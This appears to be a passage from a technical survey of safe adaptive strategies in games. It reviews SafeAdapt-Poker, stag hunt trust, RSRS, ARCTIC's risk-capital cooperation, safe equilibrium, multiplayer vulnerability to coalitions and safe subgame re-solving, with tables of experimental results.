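The agent also compares the opponent's recent actions with their longer history. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the agent returns to the anchor and starts a new summary of recent play.

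The budget gives a bound on how much the agent's results can differ from the anchor's. The divergences at successive decisions add up to at most B, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in the probability of any event to √(B/2). If the session's total return always lies between −U and U, the expected returns differ by at most

$$2U\sqrt{B/2}=U\sqrt{2B}.$$

This bound is too loose to be useful in poker. A player can lose up to 13 chips in a hand of Leduc, so even with B = 0.01, the smallest budget in the tests, the bound allows a loss of about 1.8 chips per hand relative to the anchor. That is more than the player would lose by folding every hand. The bound also does not limit how exploitable the anchor itself is. The evidence for the method's safety therefore comes from experiments.

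Hu and colleagues tested it in Leduc against weak and strong opponents that were not part of its training. The next table gives selected results, with gains and losses measured relative to the anchor. Hu and colleagues don't state the unit of payoff. Recovery is the number of hands the agent takes, after the opponent changes strategy, to start doing consistently better than the anchor again.

| Method | Gain against weak opponents | Result against the worst opponent | Exploitability | Recovery in hands |
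|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | More than 64 |
| Best response to the model | 0.110 | −0.185 | 0.156 | 44.6 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.041 | −0.042 | 0.058 | 28.2 |
| OX-Search | 0.059 | −0.030 | 0.041 | 16.1 |
| StratFormer | 0.066 | −0.045 | 0.052 | 17.6 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | 0.072 | −0.013 | 0.026 | 8.9 |

SafeAdapt-Poker had the second-highest gain and the smallest losses of the adaptive methods. OX-Search should never become more exploitable than its starting strategy, the anchor, if it enforces its constraints exactly. Its measured exploitability was more than twice the anchor's, which suggests that the tested version did not fully enforce those constraints. Hu and colleagues kept the agent's history and remaining budget fixed when they measured exploitability, so the figures don't include what an opponent could gain by manipulating the agent over a session.

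Separate tests covered four changes in the opponent's strategy: a switch from cautious to loose play, a switch from aggressive to passive play, a gradual change over 20 to 40 hands, and a bait-and-switch. SafeAdapt-Poker recovered fastest in all four. After the bait-and-switch, it took 11.9 hands, compared with 22.5 for OX-Search and 41.7 for a method based on simple counts. Without its change detector, the agent's result against the worst opponent fell from −0.013 to −0.036.

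The budget had a similar effect to exploitability limits in other methods. Removing it raised the gain against weak opponents from 0.072 to 0.104 in one comparison, but the worst result fell to −0.092. In sessions where the best opportunities came late, the full agent had enough budget left for 78 per cent of them, compared with 63 per cent for a version that ignored the budget's future value.

Hu and colleagues also tested the method in a simplified version of no-limit hold'em, against 12 opponents from four families. It won 42.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand more than the anchor, and its worst result against any opponent was 9.6 below the anchor's. They then looked for weaknesses using local best response, a program that searches a short way ahead for profitable replies. The program won 34.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand against SafeAdapt-Poker and 42.6 against the anchor. These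 figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so either strategy could lose more to a stronger opponent.

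## Games with common interests and games with more than two players

The guarantees so far depend on the fact that, in two-player zero-sum games, an opponent who maximizes their own payoff also minimizes the player's. In games with common interests, the most harmful opponent may be one who also ruins their own payoff, and a player who prepares for that opponent can miss most of the benefit of cooperating. With a third player, two opponents may together harm the player in ways that neither could alone.

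### What fails outside two-player zero-sum games

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* uses these payoffs, with the player's own payoff first:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0.75 |
| Player hunts hare | 0.75, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

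Hunting hare guarantees 0.25, and no strategy guarantees more, so the maximin payoff is 0.25. But the game has several equilibria with different payoffs. Each hunter earns 1 if both hunt stag, 0.25 if both hunt hare, and 0.5 on average if both choose between them with equal probability. An equilibrium strategy also no longer guarantees its equilibrium payoff. A player who hunts stag, expecting to earn 1, gets nothing if the partner hunts hare, which is also an equilibrium strategy.

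This is a practical problem for programs that learn by playing copies of themselves. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives the example of a game in which both players receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. One program may learn to always choose a, and another to always choose b. Both do perfectly in training but receive 0 when they play each other.

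The maximin payoff can also be far below every equilibrium payoff. Suppose the partner in the stag hunt has a third action, sabotage, which gives the player −10 and the partner −1 whatever the player does. The partner never sabotages in equilibrium, because hunting always pays more. Every equilibrium still pays the player at least 0.25, but the maximin payoff falls to −10.

Sabotage also makes a loss limit useless, because every strategy then has the same worst case and is therefore 0-safe. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, point out that Safe Policy Selection would then play a best response to its prediction, however small the permitted risk.

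The earlier loss limits remain valid. A player can ignore the opponent's real payoffs and solve the game as if the opponent wanted only to minimise the player's. The value of this substitute game is the maximin payoff, and ε-safe best responses, running allowances and certificates all limit losses relative to it. The player has to start from a maximin strategy, since an equilibrium strategy of the real game may not be safe. However, the maximin payoff may no longer be a reasonable payoff to aim for.

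### What trust costs in the stag hunt

Suppose the player's model predicts that the partner will hunt stag, and the assumed class contains every partner who does so with probability at least p. Hunting stag then guarantees an expected payoff of p, and hunting hare guarantees 0.25 + 0.5p, so stag has the higher guarantee when p exceeds 0.5.

| p | Best strategy | Guaranteed payoff in the class | Payoff if the partner always hunts hare |
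|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hare | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | Hare | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | Stag | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | Stag | 1 | 0 |

With a partner who always hunts stag, a trusting player gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 0.75 from hunting hare. If the partner defects and hunts hare, the trusting player gets 0 instead of 0.25. Trusting the partner therefore raises the player's payoff by 0.25 if the partner hunts stag and lowers it by the same amount if the partner defects.

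A selfish partner who knows the player's strategy is less dangerous than this worst case suggests. If the player is certain to hunt stag, the partner earns 1 by also hunting stag and only 0.75 by hunting hare. The worst case therefore requires a partner who gives up 0.25 to lower the player's payoff by 1. A method that treats every partner whose behaviour is uncertain as hostile does not distinguish selfish partners from hostile ones.

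### Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety

Damer and Gini's method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS), prepares separately for a selfish opponent and a hostile one. It assumes that the opponent follows the prediction σ̂₂ with probability p. Otherwise, the opponent knows the player's mixed strategy and chooses the action that is best for themselves. The player maximises the expected payoff under this assumption, but may use only strategies that stay within ε of the maximin payoff against every action. (Damer and Gini write w for p and r for ε.)

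Treating the player as a Stackelberg leader, who commits to a strategy first, is a convenient way to prepare for an opponent who predicts the player's strategy well, even though the player makes no such commitment.

To find the response, a program takes each opponent action b in turn and solves a linear program that makes b the opponent's best reply:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\sigma_1}\quad & p\,u_1(\sigma_1,\hat\sigma_2)+(1-p)\,u_1(\sigma_1,b)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & u_2(\sigma_1,b)\ge u_2(\sigma_1,b')\quad\text{for every opponent action } b',\\ & u_1(\sigma_1,b')\ge v_1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every opponent action } b'.\end{aligned}$$

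Here v₁ is the maximin payoff, and σ₁ must be a valid mixed strategy. The program keeps the solution with the highest value. Some actions may have no solution because they are never the opponent's best reply. Total computation grows only polynomially with the number of actions.

Damer and Gini illustrate the method with a five-action version of Rock-Paper-Scissors that adds Spock and Lizard. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but both players also gain 0.5 for certain pairs of actions and lose 0.5 for the others. Players therefore compete but share some interests. Suppose the opponent is predicted to play rock and ε is 1.5, which permits any strategy. The last column of this table is derived from the published payoffs.

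| Strategy | Against the prediction | Against a selfish opponent | Against a hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play (maximin) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spock 0.6, scissors 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Spock | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Spock is the best response to rock. As p rises past 0.6, the best strategy changes from the mixture to pure Spock. At p = 0.6, both have the same weighted payoff, 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Moving from the mixture to Spock gains 0.8 against the prediction and loses 1.2 against a selfish opponent, so the ratio of gain to loss is 2/3. Damer and Gini prove that this ratio equals (1 − p)/p at every such switch, so p determines how much loss against a selfish opponent the player will accept for each unit of gain against the prediction.

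The 0.7 against a selfish opponent is calculated by assuming that the opponent chooses rock, but paper would earn the opponent just as much against the mixture. If the opponent chose paper, the player would earn −0.1. The player can avoid this by choosing Spock slightly less often, which makes rock strictly better for the opponent and barely reduces what the player earns.

In a repeated game, RSRS estimates p from the opponent's past actions. It initially assumes that the opponent is equally likely to follow the prediction or respond to the player's strategy, then updates both probabilities after each round. It uses the quantal model for the responding opponent, so someone who always picks the second-best reply still counts as responsive. Safe Policy Selection sets ε.

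Damer and Gini ran 100-round matches in three games. They used a crude predictor, fictitious play, to test the methods with bad predictions. In the five-action game, RSRS needed 10 to 20 rounds to recognise an opponent who knew the player's mixed strategy and replied selfishly, and then did well. Safe Policy Selection treated the same opponent as hostile and earned only the maximin payoff. Restricted Nash responses also did worse than RSRS, because they require the player's strategy to be a best response to the opponent's. A player who commits first can choose a different strategy that draws a more favourable reply.

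The Traveller's Dilemma shows how large this advantage can be. Both players name a number from 1 to 10 and receive the lower of the two. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 1 extra and the other loses 1. Repeated undercutting leads both players to name 1, which Damer and Gini treat as the equilibrium. But if a player commits to 10, a selfish opponent does best by naming 9 or 10, which leaves the player with 8 or 10. In the worst case, the opponent names 1 and the player gets 0 instead of the maximin payoff of 1. Committing to 10 therefore risks 1 point for a possible gain of at least 7. In the tests, methods based on commitment did well against the selfish opponent, while the others moved towards the equilibrium.

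Against hostile opponents, the safety limit was essential. The version without it did worse than restricted Nash responses in the five-action game and was the only method that failed to reach the maximin strategy in the Traveller's Dilemma. RSRS was also slow to react when an opponent observed for 50 rounds before starting to exploit it, because by then RSRS had built up a large allowance and assigned a very low probability to the opponent responding to its strategy.

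Damer and Gini have no performance guarantee for the way RSRS learns p. They also note that a mildly hostile opponent can limit RSRS to the maximin payoff, even when RSRS would do better by offering that opponent more in return for cooperation.

Damer (2019), in *Cooperation in Games*, estimates how much weight an opponent gives to the player's payoff. A weight of 0 means indifference, 1 means that the opponent values both payoffs equally, and −1 means pure rivalry. Asking the opponent doesn't work, because an indifferent opponent gets the highest payoff by claiming a weight of 1, and believing such claims nearly always lowers the player's payoff. Damer's agent therefore infers the weight from the opponent's past actions and adopts a weight 0.1 higher for itself, up to a maximum of 1. Two such agents gradually reach full cooperation.

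### Financing cooperation from earlier gains

*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* treats cooperation as an investment. An agent first risks a small amount by cooperating, then uses whatever it earns from the partner's cooperation to take larger risks. It aims to do well with partners who respond to cooperation by cooperating more, while keeping its total expected payoff against a hostile partner at most ε below the maximin total. Complete safety would require defecting in every round, and the best result with a responsive partner would require cooperating in every round, but in a long match a small ε is enough to achieve most of both.

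In the stag hunt, for example, a player who hunts stag with probability x can lose at most x/4 relative to the maximin payoff, so an allowance k permits any x up to 4k. Suppose the player starts with an allowance of 0.01 and uses as much of it as possible each round. The partner hunts hare in the first round, then hunts stag with the player's probability from the previous round. For simplicity, the player can see the partner's probabilities.

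| Round | Allowance | Player's probability of stag | Partner's probability of stag | Payoff above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 13 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 14 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The allowance doubles every two rounds at first, and both players hunt stag from the 14th round onwards. If the partner had hunted only hare, the player would have lost 0.01 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

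The paper proves a general version of this result. Let P be the payoff when both players defect and S the payoff of a player who cooperates alone. Suppose the agent's expected payoff in each round exceeds the maximin payoff by d times the probability with which it cooperated in the previous round. The probability of cooperating can then grow each round by a factor of

$$\Phi=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4C}}{2},\qquad C=\frac{d}{P-S}.$$

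The number of rounds before full cooperation therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. In a long enough match, the early caution reduces the total payoff by a fixed amount, however many rounds follow. The formula overestimates the speed because it leaves out what the agent loses by cooperating in the current round. In the early rounds of the stag hunt, d is about 0.5 and P − S is 0.25, so Φ is 2 and the formula predicts doubling every round instead of every two rounds.

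The paper's algorithm, ARCTIC, starts with ε = 0. In each round, it plays a best response to the belief that the partner is hostile with probability 1 − ε and responsive with probability ε. It then increases ε by the amount its expected payoff exceeds the maximin payoff v₁, capping ε at 1. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, each round's strategy is ε-safe when that round is considered alone. A maximin strategy would earn at least v₁ against either type of partner, so a best response with worst payoff W satisfies (1 − ε)W + ε ≥ v₁, and hence W ≥ v₁ − ε.

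However, ARCTIC also counts the future rewards of building trust, which can add up to much more than 1. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.75 for mutual cooperation and 0.25 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9 and a long match, ARCTIC's condition for cooperating permits full cooperation once ε is about 0.04. If the partner then defects, the agent gets 0.25 less than it would have by defecting too, a loss more than six times ε. A designer who needs a strict limit should also cap the probability of cooperating, as in the stag hunt example.

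The paper tested neural networks trained on this principle in matches of 100 rounds. Its stag hunt results include scores for an ordinary learning agent, an agent trained to expect responsive partners, and a hostile agent. Each row gives one agent's scores. Hunting hare throughout guarantees 25 points, and full cooperation earns 100.

| Agent | With the ordinary learner | With the trusting agent | With a copy of itself | With the hostile agent |
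|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Trusting agent | 99.3 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, starting with ε = 0 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, starting with ε = 1 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

ARCTIC gave up about 5 points with cooperative partners and avoided a loss of almost 25 with the hostile one. It did badly with a copy of itself when both started with no allowance, because each waited for the other to take the first risk. A starting allowance of 1 raised its score with the copy from 27.0 to 73.4 and lowered its score against the hostile agent by only 0.25 points.

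Cooperation was harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always scores more than cooperating in a single round. Two copies of ARCTIC scored 34 points each without a starting allowance and 45 with one, compared with 75 for full cooperation and 25 for mutual defection.

To use the method, a designer must know the maximin payoff and what counts as cooperation, which is difficult in complicated games. The method also doesn't protect the agent from an unfair division, because a partner can keep nearly all the benefit of cooperation as long as the agent earns slightly more than its maximin payoff.

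A similar trade-off appears in the training of language models. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) rewards models for their payoff with cooperative partners and penalizes them for losses to a fixed pool of adversaries and for harmful collusion. In Kuhn poker, the pool had no advantage against the best version of either model trained this way. This result covers only the adversaries in the pool, not the true worst case.

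### Safe equilibrium

Ganzfried's safe equilibrium also mixes selfish and hostile behaviour. The opponent minimises the player's payoff with probability q and plays a best response otherwise, while the player plays a best response to this mixture. At q = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at q = 1 the player uses a maximin strategy. Unlike in RSRS, the player doesn't commit first, so both sides' strategies must be consistent with each other. A designer with an opponent model can replace the hostile part with it, which extends restricted Nash responses to games that are not zero-sum.

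A safe equilibrium always exists. Ganzfried proves this by splitting each player into a selfish half and a hostile half, which gives a four-player game, and then applying Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium.

His first example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10 per cent of the time. As q rises from 0 to 0.1, the opponent's selfish part goes straight less often to compensate for the hostile part, and the player's strategy stays the same. When q is above 0.1, the player always swerves, which is the maximin strategy.

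A game can have more than one safe equilibrium, and the concept doesn't determine which one to expect. For q below 0.1, Chicken also has a safe equilibrium in which the player always goes straight and the opponent, when acting selfishly, always swerves. A player who adopts it while the opponent follows a different equilibrium risks a crash.

Ganzfried's second example is a security game with three targets. The last column below follows from his payoffs.

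| q | Probability of defending each target | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.314 | 0.314, 0.466, 0.220 | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 0.444, 0.367, 0.190 | −1.77 |
| Above 0.569 | 0.614, 0.013, 0.373 | −0.96 |

The strategy in the top row is also the defender's equilibrium strategy, and it earns −0.96 if the attacker plays the equilibrium too, while the maximin strategy in the bottom row earns −0.96 against every attack. A defender with any doubt about the attacker could therefore use the maximin strategy without lowering the equilibrium payoff, yet the defender's safe equilibrium strategy is the more exploitable one until q reaches 0.314. Safe equilibrium describes behaviour that is consistent for both players, and a player who wants a loss limit must add one separately.

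Computing a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact program took less than a second on average for two players with 20 actions each, but almost eight minutes for three players with only five each.

### When several opponents can act together

With three or more players, even a game with a constant total payoff may have no single value. Suppose a player and two opponents each choose heads or tails, and the player loses 1 point to the opponents if all three match. By tossing a fair coin, the player limits the expected loss to 1/2, which is the loss if both opponents choose heads. If the opponents toss separate fair coins, the expected loss is 1/4 whatever the player does. Without a shared coin, they can't force a higher expected loss on a player who knows their probabilities and can respond to them. In a two-player zero-sum game, the lowest limit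 a player can put on the expected loss always equals the highest expected loss the opponent can force.

The safest approach is to treat all the opponents as a single adversary. This makes the game a two-player zero-sum game, so the earlier loss limits hold even if the opponents coordinate perfectly. In poker, colluding opponents might also share their cards, so the adversary has to be able to see all of their hands. A player who assumes that the opponents act independently may be able to expect a higher payoff, but loses the guarantee if they collude.

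An equilibrium strategy offers no such protection, because the definition of equilibrium covers only one player changing strategy at a time. MacQueen and Wright show this with a game in which player 0 can relax or defend, and players 1 and 2 can attack player 0 or each other. Each attack on a relaxed player 0 transfers β points to the attacker. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, neither gains anything, but if one of them switches to attacking player 0, the other takes β points from the one that switched.

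In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while the other two players attack each other, and everyone earns 0. If only one of them attacks player 0 instead, that player gains β from player 0 but loses β to the other attacker. If both attack player 0, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β. This requires them to coordinate, but not to be hostile to player 0. Player 0 could have guaranteed a payoff of 0 by defending.

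MacQueen and Wright measure this risk as vulnerability, which is how far a player's payoff can fall when the others switch to different strategies. If player i uses the strategy sᵢ, the full set of strategies is s, and S′ is the set of strategies the others might use, then

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i(s,S')=u_i(s)-\min_{s'\in S'}u_i(s_i,s').$$

S′ is the class of joint strategies that the opponents are assumed to play. MacQueen and Wright assume that the opponents cannot correlate their choices. S′ might include only strategies that other self-trained programs could learn.

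They also show that vulnerability stays small in some constant-sum polymatrix games. In these games, each player plays a separate two-player constant-sum game against every opponent, using the same action in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. If every equilibrium of the whole game is also within γ of an equilibrium in each of the smaller games, no opponent can gain more than γ from the player by switching strategy. The player therefore loses at most γ per opponent, even if they all switch together. In the attack game, γ is β and player 0 has two opponents, so this bound exactly equals the loss of 2β.

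MacQueen and Wright's experiments suggest that the strategies learned in multiplayer Leduc poker nearly have this structure. This may help explain why self-trained programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer hold'em despite having no theoretical guarantee.

Ganzfried's definition of safe equilibrium for several players has the same limitation as ordinary equilibrium, because each hostile opponent minimises the player's payoff separately, taking the others' strategies as given. If only a joint attack could hurt the player, a safe equilibrium might therefore contain no attack.

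### Re-solving with several players

The safety proofs for two-player re-solving rely on the opponent's gain being the player's loss. With three players, a new strategy can move payoff from one opponent to another and leave the player's own payoff unchanged.

*Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, from November 2026, gives an example. The re-solving player switches to an action that takes 1 point from opponent J and gives 1 point to opponent K. J can now recover that point by deviating. J's best possible payoff hasn't risen, so checking that payoff alone would not detect the problem. The change appears only in K's payoff, so a safety check has to cover every opponent.

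The paper measures safety by the best-response gap, the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. If σ is the full set of strategies before re-solving and σ′ the set afterwards, it proves that

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\sigma')\le\mathrm{Gap}(\sigma)+A+\sum_q M_q+\Theta+e.$$

- A is the payoff that the re-solving player could have gained in the subgame but had not yet collected.
- M_q measures how much more opponent q could earn in the subgame than the blueprint strategy allowed.
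- Θ limits the change in the players' total payoff. It is zero in any constant-sum game, including poker without a house fee.
- e is the error in solving the subgame.

After re-solving, a program can use a version of this bound to decide whether to play the new strategy or keep the blueprint. This decision requires one best-response calculation inside the subgame for each opponent. The paper tested the rule in three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker and counted a re-solve as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes. The standard method is the one for two players, and the corrected method also accounts for how likely all the players are to reach each situation.

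| Method | Harmful in Kuhn | Accepted in Kuhn | Harmful in Leduc | Accepted in Leduc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% | 12% | 80% |
| Standard re-solving | 29% | 41% | 2% | 86% |
| Corrected re-solving | 20% | 43% | 2% | 87% |

No harmful re-solve passed the check, but many harmless ones also failed it, especially in Kuhn poker, where 71 per cent of the standard re-solves were harmless but only 41 per cent passed. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took about 27 seconds, while re-solving took a median of 170 minutes.

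*When Are We Near Nash?* (2026) gives another way to bound the gap in games that are not zero-sum. It uses the running regret totals that the solver already keeps, so it needs no best-response calculation. With three or more players, the bound includes an extra term for imbalances between coalitions.

A small gap doesn't limit how much the player can lose. In the attack game, the equilibrium has a gap of zero, yet player 0 loses 2β if both opponents attack them. The re-solving theorem also assumes that the players act independently, which excludes teams and shared signals, and that the search reaches the end of the game, which excludes depth-limited search. A program that passed every check could therefore still lose heavily to two opponents who coordinate.
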